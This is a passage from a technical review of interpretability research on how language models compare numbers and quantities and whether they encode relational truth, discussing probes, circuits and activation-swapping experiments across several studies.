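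The circuit carries over to some other prompts. When Hanna and colleagues disabled the rest of the model, the circuit recovered 98.8 per cent of performance on sentences saying that an event started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9 per cent on price ranges for luxury goods. It recovered only 67.8 per cent on a rising list of years, but adding another MLP and two more heads raised this to 90.3 per cent.

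### Checking a price against two bounds

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied a task in which the prompt contains both numbers in each comparison. They instructed Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time.

The researchers wrote down four procedures for deciding whether a price falls within a range and tested which one matched the model's internal steps. The first computes a yes-or-no variable for whether the price is above the lower bound, then checks the upper bound. The second computes a separate yes-or-no variable for each bound. The third finds the midpoint of the range and measures how far the price is from it. The fourth treats the range as a single unit.

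The test copies part of an activation from one prompt into another. In the first prompt, for example, a price of 1.00 falls outside the range 2.00 to 6.00, and in the second, a price of 5.00 falls within the range 3.00 to 8.00. If Alpaca has a variable for "above the lower bound", copying it from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to yes, because 1.00 is already below the upper bound of 6.00. Wu and colleagues used optimization to find which part of the activation to copy, then counted how often the model's new answer matched the procedure's prediction.

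| Procedure | Highest rate of matching answers |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no variable for the lower bound | 0.90 |
| Yes-or-no variable for each bound | 0.86 |
| Distance from the midpoint | 0.70 |
| The range as a unit | 0.72 |

Swapping randomly chosen parts gave about 0.50 for the first two procedures and 0.60 for the others, so the yes-or-no variables scored clearly higher than random swaps. The match was best around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and the information later moved to the last token. A search this flexible could find structure by chance, so Wu and colleagues repeated it on a model with random weights. The match there reached up to 0.69, about what always giving the most common answer would achieve, but dropped to zero on changed prompts. In Alpaca, a variable found with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars worked equally well for 2.51 to 5.51.

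These results show that the outcome of each comparison is stored separately and affects the answer, but not that it is stored as a plain yes or no. The activation could instead hold the price minus the lower bound, with later layers reading only whether this is positive. Swapping it would then change the answers in the same way. None of the four procedures includes such a signed difference. The midpoint procedure involves subtraction, but Wu and colleagues swapped only the midpoint. To distinguish the two possibilities, they would need an output that depends on how far the price is from the bound.

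Each variable also took up 5 to 10 per cent of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400, whereas a truth direction takes up only one. The swapped part may therefore contain information besides the variable it is named after.

### Measuring the space left on a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does report a graded difference, in a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to count the characters on the current line, compare that count with the length of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

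A linear regression can predict the character count almost perfectly after layer 1, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, mostly in six dimensions, rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The curve makes the comparison possible. An attention head computes how much to attend to an earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. If the count and the line width were each a single number, the result would be their product, which does not peak where they are nearly equal. On a curve, each value has its own direction, and the sum is largest when the two directions line up. Certain heads rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly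 greater width. These heads therefore attend most to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

A single attention head gives an ambiguous signal. For example, one head responds similarly when 5 and when 17 characters remain. But several heads work with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs encodes the number of characters remaining, which is the line width minus the character count. Removing this information hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break.

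The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It encodes these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions late in the network, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When this boundary was used as a classifier, it ranked a random place where the line should break above a random place where it shouldn't 91 per cent of the time. The subtraction here is a weighted sum of the two sizes, which a linear probe could also compute on larger-than statements. A probe that does this may therefore be reproducing a step the model itself takes.

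Haiku computes the signed difference between line width and character count, and later determines whether a word fits in the remaining space. Training text contains many wrapped lines, so the mechanism may be specific to this task. Even for line breaks, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that model size alone doesn't determine performance.

Gurnee and colleagues also report that they began with probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. A probe for "the first number is larger" could fail for the same reason.

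### From a comparison to an asserted relation

In these tasks, GPT-2 continues a sentence, Alpaca follows an instruction and Haiku lays out text, so none of them presents the model with a claim that could be false. The closest prompt to a smaller-than statement is one Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2, "1732 is smaller than 17", which has to be completed with a larger year. The year circuit would have solved it, but GPT-2 used entirely different components and always repeated the starting year.

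The circuit also activates when it shouldn't. A war that ended in 1732 must have started earlier, yet GPT-2 uses the same circuit to predict a later year for the start. It makes the same mistake with years BC, and it tends to continue even short random lists of years with a larger number. So the circuit favors larger numbers regardless of the relation the sentence calls for, much as a probe trained on larger-than statements in LLaMA-2-13B gives the wrong answer when the relation word changes.

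Alpaca's variables are more flexible. Wu and colleagues changed the instruction from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", and the variables they had already found worked almost as well, except near the output. Alpaca therefore represents the outcome of the comparison separately from the word it answers with. But "True" in this task means that the price is in the range, not that somebody's statement about the price is correct.

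The same swapping method could test for relational truth directly. While the model processes the false statement "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", researchers could replace part of its activation with the same part from "Seventy-four is smaller than sixty-one", which is also false but has the larger number first. If that part holds the order of the numbers, the model should judge the original statement true. If it holds the truth of the statement, the model should still judge it false. Copying from "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four", which is true and has the numbers in the original order, should change the model's judgment only if the part holds truth.

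## Comparing quantities that the model must first remember

To answer "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" by comparing dates, a model has to recall numbers that the question doesn't give. It must remember that Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987, then work out which year is earlier. This combines the recall needed to judge "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" with the comparison needed to judge "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) used such questions to test whether models encode the recalled values in a simple form and use them to answer. They asked three models, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, about birth dates, death dates and latitudes.

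### Finding a birth year in an activation

Their method comes from *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), which applied it to questions about one entity at a time, such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" Heinzerling and Inui took the activation at the last token of the name and looked for directions that predict the year the model gives, whether or not that year is correct.

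Unlike principal component analysis, partial least squares regression finds directions that vary together with a chosen number. If person i has activation xᵢ and birth year yᵢ, the first direction is proportional to

Σ (yᵢ − mean year) · (xᵢ − mean activation)

The sum counts people born later than average positively and people born earlier negatively, so it points from early births towards late ones. The method then removes what this direction accounts for, finds another direction in what is left, and repeats. The predicted year is a weighted sum of the positions along these few directions.

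If y takes only two values, such as "yes" and "no", the formula gives the direction of a mass-mean probe.

In Llama 2 13B, seven directions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in birth years. The best fits accounted for at least 79 per cent of the variation in death years, populations, latitudes and longitudes, but only 43 per cent for elevations. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the values among the entities, they found no predictive directions.

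They then added multiples of single directions to the activations of entities they had not used for fitting. Llama 2 13B normally gives 1902 as Popper's birth year. Pushing along the fifth direction moved the answer from 1880 at one extreme to 2012 at the other, without ever reversing. Along the first direction, a moderate push towards earlier years gave 1619, but the largest gave 1815. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the answer jumped from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, roughly the world's population. These directions control whether the stated value rises or falls much better than they control how far it moves, but a comparison needs only the order.

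### From the names to the answer

El-Shangiti and colleagues fitted directions of this kind to the entities in comparison questions. When they shifted activations within the resulting subspace, the models' answers changed. The table breaks one question into steps and gives the evidence for each.

| Step | "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the people | "Cristiano" refers to the footballer | Assumed |
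| Recall the values | The activations encode 1985 and 1987 | A few directions predict the values |
| Use the values | Later layers read the encoded years | Shifting the activations changes answers |
| Compare them | 1985 is earlier than 1987 | Assumed, since the edits don't locate a comparison |
| Apply the relation | The order of the years fits "before" | Untested, since the relation never reverses |
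| Answer | "Yes" | Observed |

Suppose an edit moves Cristiano's encoded birth year past 1987. The answer should change to "No" whether the model gets its answer from a signed difference or has a separate representation of whether the claim is true. Either would depend on the encoded birth year, so the new answer cannot show which one the model contains.

The edit could also work by making the model more inclined to say "No", whatever the question. If it instead changes an encoded birth year, moving Cristiano's year later should favor "No", and moving Messi's later should favor "Yes". Both effects should reverse if the question asks whether Cristiano was born *after* Messi. That reversal would at least show that the model combines the edited order with the relation word, though not where it does so.

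The study's wordings don't allow this check. Each attribute has ten, including "Is X senior to Y?" and "Did X precede Y in birth?", but for births and deaths the question is always whether the first person came earlier, and for latitude it is always whether the first place is farther north. For each attribute, the signed difference therefore has the same sign whenever the answer is "yes", as it does for every true statement in a dataset of only larger-than statements.

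The study also used partial least squares with five directions to predict the yes-or-no outcome from the activation over the last token of the question. The predictions were almost perfect for births and deaths, and less accurate for latitudes. The predictor could be detecting relational truth or just the order of the two values. It could also be detecting the answer the model is about to give, because the activation comes from the end of the network.

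Recalled quantities are harder to read from the wording than written numbers, because the names "Cristiano" and "Messi" don't contain any part of a birth date. Names can still give hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) ask whether Bermudo II of León was born earlier than Bernardin Frankopan, and whether Yellowstone County, MT is north of Pecos County, TX. A state abbreviation gives a rough latitude, and a royal title suggests a period, so two footballers born two years apart make a better test than a medieval king and a footballer.

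### A comparison circuit in a small model

The step that El-Shangiti and colleagues had to assume can be observed in a much smaller model. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, each with one of 20 ordered values. The training data included every value but only some of the comparisons. Given an attribute and two entities, the model had to produce the right relation, such as "younger", "contemporary" or "older".

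The model first memorised its training data. It reliably answered comparisons it had not seen only after much longer training, and this delayed improvement is known as grokking. By then it could also compare values that had never appeared in a training comparison.

Wang and colleagues traced how the model made these comparisons by swapping activations between questions that differed in one token. By layer 5, the activations at the two names contained the two values. The upper layers compared these values and selected the relation. The same lower layers retrieved both values in parallel, which would explain why the model did as well on new facts as on familiar ones. The same kind of model failed on new facts when it had to chain them. To complete "Barack's wife is born in", for example, it must identify the wife before it can look up her birthplace, so the birthplace has to be stored again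 in higher layers.

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues never stated the values of some entities and gave only some of their comparisons with other entities. The model still inferred most of the missing values and got 99.3 per cent of the test comparisons between those entities right, which it could not have done by memorising a list of pairs. Guessing would get a third right.

But this model outputs the relation instead of judging a claim that contains it, so it doesn't need to represent whether "A is older than B" is true. Its circuit explains how a model could compare recalled values, but doesn't show whether models represent the truth of relational claims.

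*Physics of Language Models* (2023), which also used controlled experiments on synthetic data, reports a less encouraging result. Models recalled stored attributes well but struggled with even simple comparisons unless they wrote out intermediate steps during both training and use. The amount and mix of training may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' main run had about seven training comparisons for every stated fact, and web text probably has a lower ratio for most people's birthdays. The weakness is evidently not total, since the models that El-Shangiti and colleagues tested had to answer with a single word and did better on births and deaths than on latitudes.

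### Asking the question both ways round

If one place is south of another, the second cannot be south of the first. Arcuschin and colleagues used this constraint to test 15 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on dates, ages, lengths, areas and locations. Each pair of entities appears in four questions, with "larger" or "smaller" (or the equivalent) and with the names in either order. These are the same four combinations as in the statements about sixty-one and seventy-four.

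The test asks two questions that use the same relation word but swap the names, so one answer should be "Yes" and the other "No". Every model answered each question ten times, after reasoning step by step. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair if it met two conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, and the model had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against its general tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" to questions of that type.

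The share of the 4,834 pairs flagged was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The lowest figures are hard to interpret because an estimated 2 per cent of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said "No" again, explaining that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

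A contradiction like this could begin with recall, since a different wording may lead the model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models often cited different facts in the two directions, such as two release dates for one film. But in 18 per cent of the flagged pairs for the median model, the argument changed without such a change in the facts. In those cases the model seems to have had the values it needed but failed to relate them consistently.

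Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that always took the more famous city to be the larger one would answer both questions consistently without recalling any population. The test only compares questions that use the same relation word. "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y smaller than X?" must have the same answer, so comparing a model's answers to them would show whether it handles the two words alike. The published questions already include both.

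### When models don't use the values they can recall

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, 2025) directly tested fame as a shortcut, along with two others. They gave ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The questions covered ten attributes, from city populations to the hotness of peppers. The researchers asked for the higher value in half of the prompt templates and the lower value in the other half, and presented the entities in both orders. The models also estimated each value in separate prompts.

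Ranking the entities by these estimates gave substantially better results than asking the models to compare them. The smallest models were barely better than chance at comparing entities. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B estimated values more accurately than some much larger models but compared entities less accurately.

To separate the shortcuts from knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues selected questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. For each cue, they divided a model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue had no effect.

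| Cue | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|
| Order in which the question names the entities | Largest effect among the shortcuts, almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity of the entity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words such as "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own estimates | Up to about 1.5 in the largest models |

Swapping the names would show whether a model relies on their order, but not whether it relies on their popularity. Popularity may also confound directions found by partial least squares. Famous cities tend to be large, so a direction that predicts population may partly encode popularity.

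A logistic regression on popularity, word association and option order predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own estimates of the quantities did. The regression resembles a text-only baseline, except that it predicts a model's answer instead of the correct one.

The largest models were more likely to follow their estimates when the two values were far apart. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the average gap (on a logarithmic scale) was about 0.8 standard deviations wider when the choice followed the estimates than when it followed the shortcuts. The 1-billion-parameter models showed almost no difference. This looks like the distance effect, which was missing when Llama 3 8B compared written numbers digit by digit.

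Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose between two strategies, using their knowledge when it is reliable and shortcuts when it isn't. A simpler explanation, which involves no choice of strategy, is that a model always adds up noisy evidence from values, fame and word order. This fits the same pattern because the values would outweigh the other cues only when the gap between them is wide.

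Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points and made their choices agree more often with their estimates. In many reasoning traces, however, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. Lehmann and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so their results don't show whether a model that wrongly picks the shorter river still has the right order in its activations.

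## Models that encode the right ranking but state the wrong one

Written numbers make it easier to test whether a model can encode the right order but name the wrong item, because the question supplies both values. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Fengting Yuchi, Li Du and Jason Eisner asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models named the right number only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, but linear probes trained on their activations identified the larger number 93.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time.

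### Questions in mixed notation

Yuchi and colleagues generated 11,200 pairs of numbers, 1,400 for each length from two to nine digits, and rewrote one number in each pair in scientific notation. They trained probes on 8,000 pairs, chose settings on 1,600 and tested on the remaining 1,600. All seven models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some were trained only to continue text, and others were further trained to follow instructions or to imitate a reasoning model.

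The model gave its stated answers after seeing one worked example and then the test question. The example was always the question of whether 9.9 × 10² or 100 is larger, followed by the correct answer. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, with the example left out.

| Model | Probe correct (%) | Stated answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 96.44 | 50.00 |
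| Llama-2-7B | 98.44 | 50.81 |
| OLMo-2-1124-7B | 93.50 | 53.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.81 | 55.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.62 | 57.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.38 | 64.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.88 | 70.00 |

Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B did no better than guessing, which on 1,600 questions usually scores within about 2.5 points of 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 94.19 per cent and its smaller version 92.12 per cent, but nobody outside OpenAI can probe either model because the company doesn't release their activations.

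According to a footnote, the models compare two numbers in the same notation with 100 per cent accuracy, which would mean they have difficulty only when the notations differ. That accuracy can't hold for every pair, because Llama 3 8B made some mistakes in Levy and Geva's test on whole numbers that differ in a single digit, though randomly drawn pairs are seldom that close.

The probes for number size may help explain why mixing notations is hard. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both notations explained more than 99.8 per cent of the variation in log-magnitude. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals explained 56 per cent when tested on scientific notation, and the reverse test gave 34 per cent. Yuchi and colleagues attribute this to training the probes on only one kind of data. But perhaps the model also has a separate size direction for each notation. If its later layers used those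 directions to compare numbers, it would do well within a notation and badly across two.

### Three ways to read the order

Yuchi and colleagues tried three readouts of which number is larger.

| Readout | Where the probe reads | Behaviour as the numbers come close |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the logarithm of each number, then compare the two predictions | Last token of each number | Gets worse once the ratio is below 2, and falls to chance below about 1.15 |
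| Predict the logarithm of the ratio, log₂(a/b), and check its sign | Last token of the prompt | Also gets worse, but more slowly |
| Classify directly whether a is larger than b | Last token of the prompt | Much more robust in four models, similar to the log-ratio in the other three |

Separate sizes fail on close pairs because they are too noisy. The numbers run from ten to a billion, and over that range a fit of 99.8 per cent still leaves room for typical errors of about 27 per cent. (For Mistral-7B, the reported median error is only 2.3 per cent. An error that small should put most pairs with a ratio of 1.1 in the right order, so it is hard to square with chance performance.)

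The log-ratio readout shows that the end of the prompt contains the signed difference between the two numbers on a logarithmic scale. It outperforms the readout of the separate sizes at every ratio in every model. This is the most direct evidence so far that models encode how far apart two written numbers are, as well as which one is larger.

The classifier's advantage is also evidence about what the activation at the end of the prompt contains. If it held only two noisy sizes, a probe that worked out the order from them would inherit the noise, whatever it was trained to predict, and would still get pairs like 570 and 580 right only about half the time. A classifier that gets such pairs right must use more precise information, possibly the result of a comparison the model made in an earlier layer, stored as something close to a yes or no. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the four models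 with robust classifiers are presumably making the comparison.

Digits are another candidate, and the way the pairs were built makes it a serious one.

### What the first digit gives away

The researchers generated pairs by digit length, so both numbers in a pair appear to have the same number of digits. If so, the exponent never matters. Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580 only requires comparing 5.7 with 5.8, and in most pairs the first digit alone is enough to tell which number is larger.

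If the leading digits are random, they differ in eight pairs out of nine. A rule that compares only these digits and guesses when they are equal is then right

8/9 + ½ × 1/9 = 94.4 per cent

of the time. Adding the second digit raises this to 99.4 per cent. Six of the seven probes beat the one-digit rule, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and none reaches the two-digit rule.

A linear probe can apply the two-digit rule if the activation contains the first two digits of each number. It multiplies the difference between the first digits by ten, adds the difference between the second digits, and checks the sign. Garg's text classifier can do the same kind of subtraction on larger-than statements. The probe would be more accurate than the log-magnitudes on close pairs even if the model had only copied the digits to the end of the prompt and never compared them.

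The main text reports no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 93.5 to 98.9 per cent a classifier could get from the characters of the question alone. Running one on the 8,000 training pairs would take little compute. A better dataset would include pairs such as 9.1 × 10² and 1,200, where the number with the larger first digit is smaller because its power of ten is lower.

This weakness makes the stated answers look worse. A model that simply named the number with the larger first digit would have scored about 94 per cent, and the open models scored far lower. GPT-4.1 scored 94.19 per cent, almost exactly the same as the rule, but it was still right 75 to 85 per cent of the time on pairs of numbers within about 7 per cent of each other, where following the rule would mostly mean guessing.

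### Do the models know the ranking?

The title says that the models know more than they can say. The comparison behind this claim is uneven, because the probes learned from 8,000 labeled pairs and the models were given one example. As with truth probes, the model may not use the direction the probe found.

The prompts differ too. The probes used activations from the bare question, while the wrong answers came after a worked example. The example may change the activations as well as the answer, so the published contrast doesn't show that the right ranking is readable when a model gives the wrong number. Training and testing the probes on the prompt with the example would settle this without new data.

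Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B nearly always named the second number, whatever the two numbers were. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the prompt's example, Llama-2-7B switched completely to naming the first, and Mistral-7B did so to a lesser extent. Both models were copying the position of the example's answer. (According to the appendix, the right answer came second in the original example, but it comes first in the printed prompt, so one of the two must be a mistake.) The models ignored the numbers' values, so their wrong answers don't show that they ranked the numbers wrongly.

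All the models improved when the prompt included up to five examples, with the answers alternating between first and second place. Most of the position bias disappeared, except in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But the open models stayed around chance on pairs of numbers within about 7 per cent of each other, and the prompt is less likely to explain that failure. Stated accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer, while the probes' accuracy did not.

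Even the layout of the prompt can determine whether a model answers correctly. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the seven models, whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. With the labels "Q:" and "A:", which Yuchi and colleagues also used, the model always got it wrong. With a plain layout ending in "Answer:", it always got it right. Copying attention patterns at layer 10 from the plain layout into the labeled one corrected the answer, and copying them in the other direction made the answer wrong.

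So the same weights can produce either answer to the same comparison, depending on how information moves through one layer. That fits the idea that a ranking can be available but unused, but the evidence is weak. Sandoval ran each layout 1,000 times with randomness switched off, and repeating a deterministic computation adds little. Of five pairs of decimals, only 9.8 and 9.11 showed both the error and the repair. Sandoval also gives contradictory accounts of the repair, writing in one place that it needs all 32 attention heads and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are enough.

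None of this concerns relational truth, because a question like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" makes no claim for a model to represent as true or false. The questions also always ask which number is larger, so a probe could be detecting either the order of the numbers or which answer is right. Asking "Which is smaller?" about the same pairs would distinguish the two.

### Training the ranking into the model

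Yuchi and colleagues noticed that models with better probes in their first three layers also gave better answers. With seven models, this is only suggestive, and the pattern doesn't hold consistently for each model's best layer. For example, Llama-2-7B has the second most accurate probe in the table but the second-worst answers.

They tested whether the link is causal by fine-tuning each model, which means training it further on the task. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns from the 8,000 training pairs to produce the right answer. In the augmented version, a classifier probe reads an activation 90 per cent of the way through the layers, and training minimises

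language-modelling loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The probe and the model are trained together. If the probe gets wrong which number is larger, the error signal adjusts both the probe and the model's earlier layers, making the order easier to read from the model.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With the probe's loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.44 | 94.56 |
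| OLMo-2-1124-7B | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.06 | 95.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.19 | 99.00 |
| Average | 91.61 | 94.83 |

Before any fine-tuning, the models' stated answers averaged 57.33 per cent accuracy, while the probes averaged 96.4 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same labeled pairs the probes received closes nearly nine tenths of that gap. The models may have encoded the ranking all along and needed only to connect it to their output, or fine-tuning may have taught them to compare across notations. The accuracies alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

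The probe's loss adds another 3.22 points on average over ordinary fine-tuning, not over the base models as the abstract says. Nearly half of that gain comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Out of 1,600 questions, Llama-2-7B answered two more correctly and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten fewer. Differences that small may well be noise, and the table doesn't show the spread across repeated runs.

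Adding the loss usually helps, which Yuchi and colleagues take as evidence that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. But the probe learns to predict whether the first number is larger, which is the answer to the question in another form, so the added loss may work simply as more supervision on the same task. They could check this by training the probe on an irrelevant property, such as whether the first number is in scientific notation, or by giving the answer more weight in ordinary fine-tuning. They acknowledge that they never changed the representations while a model was answering.

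Two studies of arithmetic change models' number representations more directly. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the precision of a model's number embeddings explains a large part of its errors in elementary arithmetic, and that correcting the embeddings to fit the pattern the study's probe found can reduce those errors. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) reports that strengthening the wave-like pattern in which models encode numbers can also reduce arithmetic errors. Both results make it more plausible that number representations play a causal role, though neither is about comparing two numbers.

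### Shortcuts in place of a common scale

The closest thing to the missing intervention comes from questions about units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. A unit works much like a power of ten here, because the number in front of it can mislead. They measured how close each comparison was by the difference between the two quantities on a common logarithmic scale:

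log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where r is the number and s the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms in base 10, this comes to about −0.04. The models were accurate when the difference was large and became much less so as it approached zero.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the true difference accounted for 69 per cent of the variation, while two cues that recorded only which number was larger and which unit was larger accounted for 82 per cent. Among close comparisons, the true difference accounted for 2 per cent and the two cues for 76 per cent. When the researchers moved activations within the subspaces aligned with each cue, the models' answers shifted in the matching direction.

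They conclude that models mostly add up these cues and don't convert both quantities to an exact common scale. This suggests another explanation for the gap between probes and answers. A probe can learn exactly the right weights for the number and the exponent from thousands of labels, while the model may weight them badly when it produces an answer. In that case, the model has the information needed to work out the ranking but doesn't know the ranking itself.

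### Current accuracy, including 9.11 and 9.9

Most of the small instruction-tuned models that Cacioli tested were close to perfect at comparing whole numbers. Decimals are the better-known weak spot. Models sometimes judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, as it would be if the two were chapter numbers.

Writing out the reasoning doesn't always help. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) quotes an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly sets aside the equal whole parts of 9.11 and 9.8, then concludes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. This is a single example, chosen to show the advantages of a model trained to use tools, but the mistake in it is in the rule the model applies to the digits.

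Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the error to tokenization, which leaves "11" and "9" as separate tokens after the decimal point. If Sandoval's result holds, tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because the numbers presumably split into the same tokens in both layouts and the model was wrong in only one layout.

Ni also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, which are no longer their makers' newest models, on whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at least 90 per cent accurate on much longer decimals than the other two did, while GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers. So models of early 2026 seem to struggle more with very long numbers than with short ones. The preprint should be read with caution, because it has a single author and its reference list still contains a reminder to verify one entry before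 submission. Ni repeats the claim that state-of-the-art models put 9.11 above 9.9 but gives no accuracy on that comparison for any of the three.

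## Recalled truths and computed truths across layers and tasks

A model can recall that Denver is in the United States, but it has to work out that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. If models represent recalled and computed truths differently, the failures of transfer between comparisons and simple facts would be one case of a much wider pattern. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for such a pattern, but they use arithmetic, counting and logic rather than larger-than statements, so they apply to comparisons only by analogy.

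### Adding steps to a simple fact

Poulis and colleagues started with statements about single cities and made them harder step by step. They used the same kind of cities throughout, so the later tasks don't require more obscure knowledge.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Boston is in the United States |
| Negated fact | The city of Boston is not in Australia |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
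| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Two counts over six cities | As above, with a second count for Greece |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The false equations are wrong by at most 10, so a rough estimate rarely reveals that they are false. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe for each task at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score of 0 means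 the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

For the first four tasks, probes tested on the task they were trained on become almost perfect in the early to middle layers. The truth of equations and of counts over five or six cities becomes readable much later. For the counts, it never becomes as clear, and the best score for five cities is about 0.8.

Probe transfer drops in the same places. Probes trained on single facts do well on negated and joined facts, at least from the middle layers on, but much worse on counts over longer lists. Training on harder statements doesn't help much. A probe trained on two-city counts scores about 0.6 on five-city counts, and one trained on two-operation equations scores about 0.65 on three-operation equations. With bare statements, probes also transfer poorly between facts and equations.

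Truth accounts for much less of the variation in activations in the computed tasks, even where a probe can find it. At layer 25, the truth direction explains 17 per cent of the variation among single facts, 1 per cent among one-operation equations and 0.5 per cent among three-operation equations. A plot of the top two principal components would probably miss a feature that small. The comparisons in LLaMA-2-70B look more like facts than equations by this measure, because their truth is visible in the top two components, though the narrow range of numbers helps make it visible.

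### What makes a task hard for a probe

Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recall and become unreliable when a model has to compute and store intermediate results. To find where counting fails, they varied the number of cities in the list. The score dropped at three cities and changed little at four or five.

A second explanation for that boundary is that a linear probe can do some of the computation by itself. Suppose the activation records, for each city, whether it is in Germany. A probe can add these up to get a count. With two cities, "exactly 2" is true only when the count is at its maximum, so the probe needs only a cut-off. With three cities, "exactly 2" is false when the count is 1 and when it is 3, and no cut-off on a sum can pick out the middle value. From three cities on, the probe can therefore detect whether the statement is true only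 if the model has already compared the count with the number stated.

Poulis and colleagues point out that success with two cities doesn't show that the model counted. The failure with three cities suggests that the model doesn't clearly represent whether the stated count is right.

The same reasoning applies to equations. A probe can classify larger-than statements on their own from a weighted sum of the quantities, but it can't classify equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" that way, because an answer that is too low (47) and one that is too high (57) are both wrong. A good score on one-operation equations is therefore better evidence of a computed truth value than a good score on larger-than statements alone. It is not better evidence than a good score on a mix of larger-than and smaller-than statements.

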